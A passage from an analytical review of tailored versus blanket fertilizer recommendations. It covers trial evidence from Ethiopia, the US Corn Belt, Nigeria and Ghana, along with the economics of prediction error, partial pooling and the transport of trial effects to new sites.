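In *Site-specific fertilizer recommendation using data driven machine learning enhanced wheat productivity*, Liben, Abera and colleagues (2024) compare machine-learned fertilizer rates with blanket rates in wheat trials at 277 sites on smallholders' land in Ethiopia. They laid out randomized plots in 2021, with the farmers taking part, and grew wheat at the tailored rate, the national blanket rate and a local blanket rate. An earlier report on the same trials, *Site-specific fertilizer recommendation using data driven machine approaches enhanced wheat productivity*, gives the gains in tonnes.

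| Tailored rate compared with | National blanket rate | Local blanket rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where it did better | 75% | 72% |
| Sites where it did worse | 14% | 21% |
| Sites with comparable results | 10% | 7% |
| Average yield gain | 16% (0.73 t/ha) | 25% (1.04 t/ha) |
| Average profit gain per hectare | $412 | $580 |

The local blanket rate yielded about 0.3 tonnes per hectare less than the national one, so advice for a smaller area isn't necessarily better.

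Although the tailored rate did better on average, it did worse than the local blanket rate at 58 of the 277 sites (21%). Liben and colleagues mention yield losses only "at a few locations". Some of those losses are probably due to chance. Suppose that uneven soil and pests give the measured difference between two rates at one site a standard deviation of 0.7 tonnes per hectare. If the tailored rate were really 0.73 tonnes better than the national rate everywhere, about 15% of sites would still show a loss, close to the 14% in the trials. But if it were really 1.04 tonnes better than the local rate everywhere, only about 7% of sites would show a loss, a third of the 21% in the trials. The local rate was therefore probably the better choice at a good number of sites.

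A ministry choosing one policy for the country can reasonably go by the average, but a farmer has only one farm, and the neighbors' gains don't make up for a poor harvest. It also matters whether the same fields lose every year. If a field that loses in one season usually gains in the next, its owner comes out ahead over time. If the model lacks data on a lasting soil condition, the same farmer loses year after year while the average stays good. One season of trials can't distinguish these cases. If the developers could identify the losing fields in advance, they could leave those on the local rate, much as the policies of Bastani and colleagues abstain on some types of unit.

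The advice was also less site-specific than its name suggests. *Smarter Fertilizer*, an article from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, which led the project, reports that the model was trained on about 20,000 observations and produced 65 different rates for the 277 sites. Each rate therefore served about four sites on average, so the advice was closer to advice by recommendation domain than to a separate rate for every field.

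Part of the gain may also come from applying more fertilizer overall. The tailored plots yielded more grain than the blanket plots but less per kilogram of phosphorus and sulfur, which suggests that they generally received more of both nutrients. A higher blanket rate might have achieved some of the same gain. To test this, the researchers would have needed another plot at each site that received the average of all the tailored rates. Bastani and colleagues' standard, that a tailored policy should beat every constant policy, requires this kind of comparison.

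Later trials covered more districts. In the 2022/23 season, the Ethiopian Institute of Agricultural Research tested the tailored rates at 25 sites in seven districts. According to CGIAR's *Transforming Ethiopian agriculture* (2024), the tailored rates yielded 14% to 20% more than traditional practice and existing research-based recommendations, and earned $475 to $665 more per hectare. CGIAR, the international research partnership that includes the Alliance, calls this validation independent, but also lists the institute among the tool's developers. Twenty-five sites are too few to estimate precisely how often the tailored rates fail.

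The project's best-known figure, a yield gain of up to 38%, rests on weaker evidence. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Wheat farmers in Ethiopia achieve up to 38% higher yields* reports gains of 16% to 38% among some 10,000 farmers who applied the advice, out of 72,800 who received it. Farmers who choose to follow new advice may well have better land or more money than those who don't. The Alliance also quotes a farmer who harvested 2.5 tonnes from half a hectare with the blanket rate and expected around 4 tonnes from the same plot with the tailored rate. The two crops grew in different seasons, and the farmer had not yet harvested the second one.

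### Thirty-one recommendations at 49 Corn Belt sites

In the American Midwest, tailored advice has had much more trouble beating a regional average. In *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020) compared 31 nitrogen recommendations for maize at 49 sites in eight states between 2014 and 2016. They counted a tool twice if it could advise both on applying all the nitrogen at planting and on splitting it between planting and later in the season. Researchers managed the plots, about half on farms and half on research stations.

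At each site they grew maize at eight nitrogen rates from 0 to 315 kg/ha, measured the optimum, and calculated how far each recommendation was from it. This is a stricter test than the Ethiopian one, where the tailored rate could beat both blanket rates and still be far from the optimum.

The measured optimum nitrogen rate ranged from 0 to 315 kg/ha, so an accurate tool would have been very useful. Only 10 of the 31 recommendations tended to be higher where the optimum was higher, and even the best, a soil nitrate test in late spring, accounted for 20% of the variation in the optimum. When the three years were analysed separately, none of the ten had a detectable relationship with the optimum in every year. Recommendations from three versions of the target-yield method tended to be higher where the crop needed less nitrogen, perhaps because productive soils also supply more of it.

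The table shows results for some of the split applications.

| Recommendation | Variation in the optimum explained | Typical error (kg/ha) | Sites within 30 kg/ha of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-spring soil nitrate test | 20% | 70 | 37% |
| Sensor that measures light reflected by the crop | No detectable relationship | 83 | 44% |
| Regional average-return rate | No detectable relationship | 72 | 42% |
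| Farmer's or research station's usual rate | No detectable relationship | 84 | 29% |
| General target-yield formula | Relationship in the wrong direction | 113 | 18% |
| Maize-N crop simulation | No detectable relationship | 122 | 14% |

The regional average-return rate, the Corn Belt blanket rate from the first section, came about as close to the optimum as the best soil test, even though it can't account for differences between fields within a region. Ransom and colleagues could evaluate it at only 36 of the 49 sites because Missouri and Nebraska had no database for calculating it.

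The tools differed even less in profit. Compared with the optimum, most lost an average of $50 to $154 per hectare, including the cost of using them, and the differences between tools were rarely statistically significant. Maize-N was the exception, losing $269. Profit changes slowly near the optimum, so moderate errors cost little. On Field A, a rate 25 kg/ha too low costs the farmer $12.50 per hectare.

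Ransom and colleagues suspect that many tools did poorly because agronomists had calibrated them in smaller areas. In earlier research, a soil nitrate test from Pennsylvania had explained 48% of the variation in the optimum, more than twice as much as any tool in the eight-state comparison. Maize-N came from the western Corn Belt. For applications at planting, it correctly identified two of the four sites with little or no response to nitrogen, but wrongly included five others.

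The same team then tried to improve the tools by adjusting 21 recommendations with soil and weather measurements from the sites (Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues, 2021, *Improving publicly available corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools*). The best adjusted tool explained 57% of the variation in the optimum, against 24% for the best unadjusted one. They called the overall improvement modest and noted that it sometimes took many additional inputs.

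Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2023), in *Combining corn N recommendation tools*, used several tools together rather than one at a time. For applications at planting, a combination of a target-yield formula, a soil nitrate test and Maize-N explained 46% of the variation. They also mention that other researchers reached 78% on the same data by first grouping the sites by how water moves through their soils. However, most of the paper's combinations lost about as much profit as the single tools did.

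The scores for the combined tools are probably optimistic because Ransom and colleagues developed and scored the combinations on the same 49 sites, although they used cross-validation to choose the settings. In one version, the recommended nitrogen rate falls as the target-yield formula's rate rises, because that formula was wrong in a consistent direction at these sites. That may not be true elsewhere. Arya and colleagues found no yield gain on land they had left out, apparently in the same 49 trials.

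### Trials on farmer-managed fields

Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021) tested the smartphone tool RiceAdvice in northern Nigeria with farmers who managed their own crops and so faced many complications that small research plots avoid. In *One Size Fits All?*, they report that households who received only the personalized advice increased their yield by 7% and their profit by 10%.

AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice*, a policy brief from the research center behind the app, describes the trial's design. The researchers randomly assigned 35 villages in Kano State, with 700 households in total, to three groups. Farmers in 17 villages received the agriculture ministry's blanket recommendation, farmers in 13 received the app's advice, and farmers in the other 5 received the app's advice and all the fertilizer it recommended. An agricultural adviser visited every farm in all three groups two to four times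 a season, so extra visits can't explain the difference.

Of these trials, this one comes closest to directly testing tailoring on working farms. The control group received blanket advice, and farmers with the app used about the same amount of fertilizer on average, so a higher overall rate doesn't explain their gain. Some used more than before and others less, and they changed the balance between urea and compound fertilizer. They also applied the compound fertilizer earlier, which blanket advice could also include.

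The gain from advice alone was 250 kg of rice and $120 per hectare, or about $104 a season for a farmer with the local average of 0.87 hectares. The estimate is imprecise because the researchers randomized whole villages, and the two groups had only 30 villages in total. The standard error is about half the estimate, so the true gain could be close to zero or close to 500 kg per hectare.

Farmers who also received the fertilizer gained 20% in yield and 23% in profit. No group in the trial received blanket advice and free fertilizer, so nobody can tell how much of the larger gain depended on tailoring the advice.

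Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice*, followed 792 Nigerian maize farmers in a randomized trial for three years. Nutrient use, yield and revenue all increased by up to 18%. Because the farmers applied more fertilizer, the yield gain combines the effect of the extra fertilizer with any effect of matching it better to the field.

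Large mechanized farms can go further and vary the rate within a field. In *Site-specific Versus Whole-field Fertility and Lime Management in Michigan Soybeans and Corn*, Swinton, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this on four 16-hectare fields belonging to two farmers. From 1998 to 2001, some strips of each field received phosphorus, potassium and lime at a uniform rate based on the field's average soil test, and others at rates that followed a soil map. The farmers managed the crops as usual and applied nitrogen uniformly. After four years, variable rates had increased costs without raising yield or profit.

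The uniform rate in Michigan was already specific to the field, so it was much harder to beat than a national blanket rate. Swinton and colleagues also used the same state formulas in both treatments to convert soil tests into fertilizer rates. If those formulas did not match how crops respond to fertilizer on these soils, a more detailed map could not correct the error. The researchers suggested that response curves for each site might make variable rates more profitable.

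Earlier US results were mixed. Swinton and colleagues summarize a 1998 review of nine university studies, in which variable rates did not cover their extra costs in half the maize and soybean experiments and in all the wheat and barley ones. Most of those experiments varied only one nutrient, so the returns from varying it had to cover the full cost of soil sampling and mapping. Sampling and spreading costs have probably changed a lot since then, so these results are a poor guide to how profitable the technology would be today.

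### Why the results differ

A farmer who uses little fertilizer can gain from almost any sensible increase. In the meta-analysis, tailored advice raised rice yields by 24% in Africa and 10% in South Asia, and in low-yielding regions it often included using more nitrogen. In China, where farmers already applied nitrogen at very high rates, higher yields typically came with large cuts. In both cases, an adviser can help a lot by correcting an error that most farmers in the area share.

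The usual rates at the Corn Belt sites averaged only 24 to 31 kg/ha above the measured optimum, so lowering them all by that amount earns little. To earn more, a tool has to identify the fields that need much more or much less nitrogen, and most of the 31 recommendations failed to do this.

The blanket rates also differed in quality, since those in the Corn Belt have a better documented basis than many African ones. A tool can beat a poor blanket rate without predicting each field's best rate very well, so the gains in Ethiopia are compatible with the weak correlations in the Midwest.

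Tailored advice probably looks better in trials managed by researchers than it would on ordinary farms. Researchers apply the advised amount on the advised date, which a farmer with little cash or labor may not manage. Chivenge and colleagues found that yield gains tended to be larger on research stations than on farms. In a few studies they looked at that covered thousands of farmers, yield gains ranged from 2% to 17% and profit gains from 4% to 48%. They consider these results comparable to their own averages, but the gains at the lower end are small.

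Studies that find no benefit are also less likely to be published. To check for this, Chivenge and colleagues plotted the studies' results against their precision. Without publication bias, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but the plot was lopsided, with gaps where some studies should have been. The researchers therefore gave more weight to studies with more replicates. This limits the influence of small studies but can't account for unpublished results, so the true average gain may be below 12%.

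The choice of sites may also favor tailored advice. All but three of the 61 publications came from Asia, and most of the rice and wheat trials were on irrigated land, because the developers of site-specific nutrient management first targeted favorable conditions. The rainfed trials in the meta-analysis also showed gains. But AfricaRice limits its app to irrigated land and lowlands with a good water supply, and says that drought-prone areas would need more data on rainfall and soil because the response to nitrogen depends heavily on soil moisture. The 7% gain in Kano is therefore weak evidence about what the app would do for rice farmers on dry uplands.

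## How well must differences between fields be predicted for tailored advice to pay?

Tailored advice pays when its errors cost less than ignoring the differences between fields. The response curve gives both costs, so an adviser can work out, before testing a tool, how accurate it must be. Most of the evidence on whether anyone can reach that accuracy comes from fertilizer trials in Africa.

### The cost of a wrong rate

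On Field A from the first section, grain sells for $0.25 per kilogram and nitrogen costs $1. Counting only grain and nitrogen, the profit per hectare is

profit = 0.25 × (2,000 + 24x − 0.08x²) − x = 500 + 5x − 0.02x²

Profit peaks at $812.50 when the farmer applies the optimum rate of 125 kg/ha. An error of d kg/ha in either direction reduces profit by $0.02d², so an error of 10 kg/ha costs $2 and an error of 50 kg/ha costs $50.

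Field B has a different optimum and a lower profit, but an error of the same size costs the same there. The 0.02 is the grain price multiplied by the 0.08 in the curve's squared term, and both fields share that term. A higher nitrogen price would lower the optimum without changing the cost of missing it. If the grain price doubled, every error would cost twice as much.

Because the error is squared, a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. Suppose Tool 1 is wrong by 10 kg/ha on nine fields out of ten and by 150 kg/ha on the tenth, while Tool 2 is wrong by 45 kg/ha on every field. Tool 1 has the smaller average error, 24 kg/ha, but it loses an average of $46.80 per hectare, compared with $40.50 for Tool 2. Similarly, the crop sensor in the Corn Belt trials came close to the optimum slightly more often than the regional rate did, but its typical error was larger.

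### When a prediction beats the average

Suppose all the curves in a region have this shape and the optimum rates have a standard deviation of 40 kg/ha. If every farmer applies the average optimum, the error on each field is the distance between its optimum and the average, so the average loss is 0.02 times the variance of the optimum rates. With tailored rates, the average loss is 0.02 times the mean squared error of the predictions. The table shows both losses, using the root mean squared error as the typical error.

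| Advice | Typical error (kg/ha) | Average loss ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimum for every field | 40 | 32 |
| Model, in the region where its developers trained it | 30 | 18 |
| Same model, in a new region with the same spread | 50 | 50 |

In the model's home region, farmers earn $14 per hectare more by using its tailored rates than by using the average rate, but in the new region they earn $18 less. A tailored rate beats the average only if its typical error is smaller than the spread of the optimum rates across fields.

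A real blanket rate may be worse than the average optimum. If the official rate is 30 kg/ha above the average, farmers lose another 0.02 × 30² = $18, which brings the total loss to $50. The model would then do no worse than the official rate, even in the new region.

The $32 is also the most that perfect predictions could earn over the average rate. Advice that costs $10 per hectare to produce pays for itself only if its typical error is below 33 kg/ha. If the spread were only 20 kg/ha, even perfect predictions would be worth $8, less than the advice costs.

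Researchers usually report accuracy as R², the share of the variation that a model explains. One way to calculate it is

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance

In the home region, R² is 1 − 900/1,600 = 0.44, and the model saves 44% of the $32. In the new region, R² is −0.56, so the predictions are worse than using the average. The next table shows the gain over the average rate for several values of R², before subtracting the cost of the advice.

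| Spread of optimum rates (kg/ha) | Gain at R² = 0.04 ($/ha) | Gain at R² = 0.3 ($/ha) | Gain at R² = 1 ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 40 | 1.28 | 9.60 | 32 |
| 80 | 5.12 | 38.40 | 128 |

Some papers instead report the squared correlation between prediction and outcome, which can be high even when every prediction is far too high or too low. The 20% for the late-spring soil nitrate test in the Corn Belt is a squared correlation. The test's typical error was 70 kg/ha, compared with 72 kg/ha for the regional rate, and that difference is worth about $6 per hectare on the imaginary curve. If rescaling the test's advice made it remove 20% of the squared error, the gain would be about $21 per hectare.

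### Pulling the estimate toward the average

An adviser doesn't have to choose between the model's rate and the regional average. Partial pooling sets a rate between them:

rate = average + w × (estimate − average)

With w = 0, everybody gets the average rate, and with w = 1, each field gets the model's estimate. Suppose that the model's error of 50 kg/ha in the new region is independent noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative and has nothing to do with the field's true optimum. A smaller w shrinks the noise, but it also shrinks the real differences between fields. The mean squared error is

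(1 − w)² × 1,600 + w² × 2,500

The average loss is smallest when the weight on the model's estimate is w = 1,600 / (1,600 + 2,500) = 0.39. If the average rate is 100 kg/ha and the model's estimate for a field is 180 kg/ha, the best rate is about 131 kg/ha. The average loss is then about $19.50 per hectare, compared with $50 for the model alone and $32 for the average rate. A model that is too inaccurate to follow on its own can therefore still save $12.50 per hectare over the average rate.

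Statisticians call this gain the expected value of sample information, which is the expected profit from deciding with the information minus the expected profit from the best decision without it. Queiroz, Perrin and colleagues (2023) use it to analyse variable-rate fertilizer in *An Expected Value of Sample Information (EVSI) Approach for Estimating the Payoff*. The value can't be negative for an adviser who knows how noisy the information is, since they could always set w to zero.

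Developers often know the size of the prediction error only in the region where they built the model. If the error there were 30 kg/ha, the best weight would be 0.64. Keeping that weight in the new region would result in a loss of $24.60, which is still less than the loss from using the average rate. Pooling also helped a little on real data. Wang and colleagues' best-performing adjustment for English wheat included pulling each predicted curve toward the long-run average.

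Partial pooling doesn't remove an unknown bias. Suppose an unmeasured soil condition makes the model's estimates 40 kg/ha too high on every field in the new region, on top of random errors of 30. The typical error is again 50, because 40² + 30² = 50². Without trials in the region, the developers have to calculate its average from the model's estimates, so that average is also 40 kg/ha too high. Pooling with a weight of 0.64 reduces the loss from random errors from $18 to about $11.50, but the $32 loss from the bias remains. Farmers therefore lose about $43.50 in total and would be better off applying the region's true average.

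Averaging more estimates of the same kind doesn't remove an error they share. The average of four independent estimates for a field has half the noise of one, but if all four are 40 kg/ha too high, the average is too. Trials in the new region would show its true average, so the developers could subtract the 40 kg/ha. But comparing averages wouldn't reveal that a model is 40 kg/ha too high on the acid fields and 40 kg/ha too low on an equal number of others, because those errors cancel.

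### Flat payoffs

Small errors cost little because an extra kilogram near the optimum costs almost as much as it earns. Economists call such a payoff flat. Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, gives the example of lime on acid soil in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earned within 5% of the maximum. On Field A, any nitrogen rate from 80 to 170 kg/ha earns within 5% of the maximum.

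Agricultural economists debated flat payoffs in 1975. One participant, Jardine, wrote that agronomists who saw flat profit curves for fertilizer reacted with "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror". Pannell found only brief mentions of the subject in economics journals over the next 30 years.

In *Flat Earth Economics* (2006), Pannell argues that flat payoffs give farmers a wide margin for error and let them consider things that the profit calculation omits. For example, a farmer short of cash can choose the low end of the range. Flat payoffs also limit how much farmers can gain from better information. Pannell expects large gains from advice only where it differs substantially from what farmers already do, and suggests that advisers concentrate on unfamiliar technologies and serious misunderstandings. This fits the trials in the previous section, where the gains were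 large on farms that had been using far too little or too much fertilizer.

Babcock and Pautsch modelled soil types in 12 Iowa counties and estimated that switching from uniform fertilizer rates to rates that vary within fields would leave farmers $1.52 to $7.43 per acre better off, before the cost of the technology. Yields would rise by at most half a bushel per acre, so most of the gain would come from buying less fertilizer.

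The argument from flatness has limits. A loss of 5% on Field A is about $40 per hectare, which could be much of what a smallholder has left after paying for seed and labor. The payoff is also only flat near the optimum, so an error of 100 kg/ha costs $200. In Pannell's example, the choice between 2 and 4 tonnes of lime hardly matters, but either is far better than none. Identifying a nutrient that a field lacks can therefore be worth much more than fine-tuning how much of it to apply.

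### Steep losses

Some inputs do serious damage just above the best rate. Crops need tiny amounts of boron, for instance, but slightly larger amounts can poison them. Van Heerwaarden, Ronner and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency, variability, and predictability of on-farm nutrient responses in four grain legumes*, cite evidence that even an ordinary fertilizer, potassium, can damage the roots of crops that already have enough of it.

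Mean squared error is the wrong measure of advice when errors in one direction cost much more than errors in the other. Suppose that applying too little costs the same as on Field A, but each kilogram above the optimum destroys $5 worth of crop. A tool that recommends 30 kg/ha too little on half the fields and 30 kg/ha too much on the other half loses $18 where it is too low and $150 where it is too high, an average of $84. If the adviser lowers every rate by 30 kg/ha, half the fields get exactly the right rate and the others get 60 kg/ha too little. The average loss drops to $36, although the mean squared error doubles. Good advice in such cases includes a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction.

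### What 399 trials of legumes could predict

Few trials measure the optimum rate of a nutrient on every field. Most compare one rate with none, which measures the response at that rate. That response is not the same as the optimum rate, but a model that can't predict which fields respond strongly is unlikely to predict each field's optimum rate.

Van Heerwaarden and colleagues analysed 399 trials on farms in Ghana, Nigeria, Uganda and Tanzania from 2015 to 2017 to see how predictable crops' responses to fertilizer are. Researchers managed the plots and grew soybean, groundnut, cowpea or climbing bean. On each farm, one plot received no fertilizer, another phosphorus, a third phosphorus and potassium, and a fourth both of these plus secondary nutrients and micronutrients such as magnesium and zinc.

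The analysis separates explainable variation from predictable variation. Explainable variation is associated with a known condition, such as this season's rain or a pest outbreak. Predictable variation is the part that someone could calculate before planting. If drought weakens the response to fertilizer, a researcher can explain a poor result after the harvest, but an adviser couldn't have used that knowledge when the farmer bought the fertilizer.

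Van Heerwaarden and colleagues first divided the variation in response among four sources: the experiment (one crop in one country and year), the district, the combination of district and season, and the individual field. They treated only the district's share as predictable from the trials alone, because some districts had trials in several years but no field did. They then trained random forests to predict the differences between fields. One version used only information available before the season, such as soil and climate maps, farm size and the farmer's opinion of the soil. Another added the season's rainfall, planting dates, pests and other facts known only later.

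| | Average gain (kg/ha) | Standard deviation (kg/ha) | Share of variation between districts | R², information from before the season | R², all information | R², map coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to phosphorus | 251 | 190 | 6% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Response to potassium | 15 | 115 | 13% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Response to other nutrients | 49 | 125 | 8% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
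| Yield without fertilizer | – | 683 | 2% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The models predicted unfertilized yield much better than the response to phosphorus, the only nutrient with a clear average benefit. Adding soil and climate data to the field's location did not improve predictions of the phosphorus response.

Nearly all the variation in the phosphorus response came, in similar amounts, from individual fields and from the combination of district and season. The researchers estimated that 80% of districts have a long-run average response between 193 and 309 kg/ha. A farmer needed a response of about 200 kg/ha to recover the cost of the fertilizer at average prices, so almost every district should get the same advice.

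Phosphorus raised the yield on 96% of fields and earned an average profit of $137 per hectare (adjusted for purchasing power). But it lost money on 30% of fields, including 11% where it lost more than $100 per hectare. Identifying just that 11% in advance and not applying phosphorus there would have raised the average profit across all the farms by more than $11 per hectare.

An R² of 0.04, meaning the model explains 4% of the variance, is too low to identify the fields where phosphorus would be unprofitable. Well-calibrated predictions would have a standard deviation of about 38 kg/ha, a fifth of the 190 kg/ha standard deviation in actual responses. Most predictions would lie between 213 and 289 kg/ha, above the break-even point. The model would recommend phosphorus on roughly nine fields in ten, which is almost the same advice as a blanket recommendation.

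The predicted grain responses to potassium were small, although potassium otherwise looks more promising. Half the locations on the map had predicted responses below 22 kg/ha, and only 5% were above 63 kg/ha. The map was also unreliable. A model with all the mapped soil and climate data explained 24% of the variation, and a model with coordinates alone explained 20%. The two models placed the strong responses in different areas, even within the region that a classifier had marked as similar to the trial sites.

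Van Heerwaarden and colleagues conclude that their data do not justify tailored recommendations and that research on the timing, placement and composition of fertilizer would probably achieve more. This conclusion is fair given the information they had, but they took soil properties from digital maps rather than from samples of each field, and they observed each field in only one season. Some of the variation between fields may come from lasting soil differences that soil tests on the farm could detect, despite the tests' large errors.

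### Noise that looks like a poor response

Part of the unexplained variation is noise from trials with only one plot per treatment, rather than real differences in response. Nziguheba and colleagues tried to separate the two in 41 sets of trials from 11 African countries, covering 515 cereal and 3,930 legume fields. They defined non-response as a yield gain of zero or less in a given season.

| Estimate of non-responsive fields | Cereals | Legumes |
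|---|---|---|
| Ignoring noise | 4.9% | 17% |
| Using the plot noise measured in other experiments | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Estimating the noise from fields with several fertilizer treatments | 0% | 15.9% |

The correction for cereals may be too strong. It uses plot noise from other experiments, which had a standard deviation of 697 kg/ha, or about 986 kg/ha for the difference between two plots. With that much noise, about 8% of fields would show no gain by chance even if every field truly gained the average of 1,365 kg/ha. Only 4.9% of fields in the trials showed no gain, which suggests that the trials were less noisy than that. For legumes, the true share of fields with no gain could be anywhere from 2% to about 35%. Even where yields do rise, a small gain may not pay for the fertilizer.

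Soil and climate maps explained 0.5% of the variation in response for cereals and 4% for legumes, no more than latitude and longitude did. Nziguheba and colleagues infer that the season's weather and local soil conditions cause most of the variation, and that their estimates of non-response may therefore hold in other parts of sub-Saharan Africa. The second inference is weak because they removed the differences between studies before looking for patterns, and each study covered one crop in one season. Average responses to fertilizer in the legume studies ranged from −27 kg/ha for groundnut in Zimbabwe to 671 kg/ha for climbing bean in Rwanda, so place and crop clearly can matter. Van Heerwaarden and Vanlauwe worked on both this paper and the one on the 399 trials.

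Noise also limits how high R² can go. Nziguheba and colleagues assumed a plot noise of 250 kg/ha for legumes. If the true response to phosphorus has a standard deviation of 190 kg/ha, only 22% of the variance in the difference between two such plots comes from the true response. Even a perfect model of the response would then have an R² of 0.22 against the raw differences. Van Heerwaarden and colleagues reduced this problem by pulling the noisy field estimates toward the average before training their models, which is a form of partial pooling. Some noise must remain, so the true response may be a little more predictable than an R² of 0.04 suggests.

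### Higher scores for maize in Ghana

The response of maize to fertilizer in Ghana appears to be more predictable. *Modeling and explaining fertilizer effect heterogeneity on maize yield in Ghana* (Kouame, Heuvelink and Bindraban, 2026) used 2,854 yields from randomized trials on research stations over 17 years. It matched unfertilized plots with fertilized plots from the same experiments, giving 10,916 comparisons. The average response was 1.4 tonnes per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

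Researchers compared a causal forest with boosted random forests, in which each new forest is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One boosted model predicted the yield response to fertilizer directly, and the other predicted the yield with and without fertilizer and took the difference. The boosted models explained 32% and 38% of the variation in response, compared with 24% for the causal forest.

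This is the opposite of what Mieno and colleagues found on simulated fields, where the causal forest was best. Part of the reason may be that the simulations compared the models with a known optimum rate, while the Ghanaian test scored them by their squared error against noisy yield differences. Kouame and colleagues point out that boosted forests directly minimize that error, whereas a causal forest is designed to give an unbiased estimate of the fertilizer's effect. The causal forest also couldn't use data on how workers placed the fertilizer, because that information doesn't exist for unfertilized plots. All three models only compared fertilized with unfertilized maize, so the study can't show which kind of model recommends better fertilizer rates.

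The scores overstate how well the models could advise a farmer. The most influential variable in two of the three models was a drought index for the growing season, and rainfall also ranked highly. Both help explain the response afterward, but nobody knows them at planting. Some other important variables are soil properties that last from year to year, and an adviser could use reliable measurements of them before the season. Fertilizer worked less well on soils high in silt, and its benefit declined sharply above about 90 to 110 mg/kg of exchangeable aluminum, which is toxic to roots in acid soil.

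As with the Ethiopian wheat models, the researchers split the Ghana data at random without keeping whole sites together. The boosted model that predicts the response directly has an added problem, because each of the 501 unfertilized plots appears in about 22 comparisons. If pests damaged one of those plots, all 22 responses would look too large, and a model trained on 20 of them could predict the other two well without learning anything about fertilizer.

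Advice for each agro-ecological zone might capture much of the benefit. In the Sudan Savannah, in the north, the average response was 2.9 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.9 to 1.3 in the other three zones. The averages and the number of comparisons in each zone imply that zone alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in response, half of what the causal forest explained. Kouame and colleagues recommend guidelines for each zone instead of a blanket recommendation, although their models produce estimates for individual locations.

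### Grasslands over several years

Repeated trials on the same plots can show whether poor responses to fertilizer last. Greig (2025), in *Still hard to predict precise fertilizer payback*, reports on a study led by Oliver Carroll at 61 grassland sites on six continents. Fertilizer increased plant growth by 43% on average but brought no increase in 26% of cases. Every site responded at least once, but only four responded in every plot and every year.

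This suggests that permanently unresponsive sites are rare. It is weaker evidence that nearly all sites are unreliable, because even a reliable site will often fail to show a gain in at least one comparison. With 15 comparisons per site and a 90% chance of a gain in each, only about one site in five will show a gain in all of them.

Andrew MacDougall, one of the researchers, told Greig that the team had hoped to identify the places where nutrients would not work. They couldn't, and he concluded that anyone interested only in yield should add nutrients everywhere. But farmers have to pay for fertilizer, and MacDougall thinks they could earn more by accepting slightly lower yields.

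MacDougall considers lack of moisture the main reason for poor responses. *Nutrient Enrichment Increases Grassland Biomass Sensitivity to Interannual Precipitation Variation* (2026), which uses other sites and years from the same research network, supports a role for rain. Fertilizer increased growth by 46% on average, and each extra millimeter of rain added about 13% more growth on fertilized plots than on unfertilized ones. But yearly rainfall explained only around 11% of the variation in growth, so even a perfect rain forecast would not explain most of the variation. These grasslands also differ from farms. The researchers chose land with no history of fertilizer use, and they measured total plant growth instead of grain.

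### Better scores, but not at new sites

The best predictions of the optimum rate itself come from the Corn Belt, where researchers measured soil and weather at the trial sites instead of relying on maps. The combined tools reached an R² of 0.46, which would be worth almost $15 per hectare on the imaginary curve with a spread of 40 kg/ha. But Ransom and colleagues calculated that R² on the same sites they had used to build the combination.

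The African studies didn't leave out whole sites either. Van Heerwaarden et al. and Nziguheba et al. tested each tree of their random forests on fields it had not been trained on, but its training data could still include other fields from the same district. Even with this advantage, their scores were close to zero for phosphorus and for cereals. The better scores, for potassium and for maize in Ghana, could fall considerably in a district without trials.

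## When can an effect measured at some sites be expected at others?

Most farmers live in districts where nobody has run a trial, so the advice they get is based on results from elsewhere. Transport means using an effect measured at some sites to infer the effect at others. Researchers can justify it by choosing the trial sites at random from all the places where farmers will use the advice. If they can't, they have to identify the conditions that change the effect and adjust for them.

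### Reweighting trial results

Suppose fertilizer adds 2.0 tonnes of grain per hectare on soil A and 0.5 on soil B. In the trials, 70% of the fields had soil A, so the average response was

0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 t/ha

In a new district, only 20% of the fields have soil A. If each soil responds as it did in the trials, the expected average there is

0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 t/ha

If the fertilizer costs as much as 1 tonne of grain, using it is profitable on average in the trials but not in the new district. A ministry that has to choose one policy for the whole district needs this calculation, but an adviser who knows the soil of each field doesn't, because the best advice in both places is to fertilize soil A but not soil B.

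In general, the effect in the new place is the sum, over all site conditions, of the effect under each condition times the frequency of that condition in the new place. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write this transport formula as

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is a condition such as the soil type. The asterisk marks the new place, and do(x) means that an experimenter set the treatment instead of people choosing it. In their example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect in each age group, and the age distribution of New York, where people are older, provides the weights for averaging these effects. For fertilizer, the trials measure the response on each soil type, and the new district needs only a soil survey.

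Pearl and Bareinboim trace the formula's arithmetic to a century-old practice in demography. A review on a Columbia University statistics blog, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), objects to Pearl's later suggestion that such problems had seemed hopeless, since statisticians already had several methods for them. One is poststratification, which weights the result for each group by the group's share of the population. Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to work out when the formula is valid.

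### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if researchers have measured every effect modifier that differs between the places. Suppose half the B fields in the new district are very acid and don't respond at all, but none of the trial fields were very acid. The true average is then 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 t/ha instead of 0.8. Researchers can ignore a condition that differs between the places but doesn't change the response, or an unmeasured modifier that is equally common on each soil in both places.

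The action must also be carried out the same way in both places. If a researcher applies a hundred kilograms of nitrogen in three portions on the right dates, and a farmer spreads the same amount all at once, three weeks late, the two fields have received different treatments.

Finally, there must be overlap. Suppose the new district has 20% soil A, 50% soil B and 30% soil C, and no trial ever took place on soil C. If c is the unknown response there, the average is

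0.2 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × c = 0.65 + 0.3c

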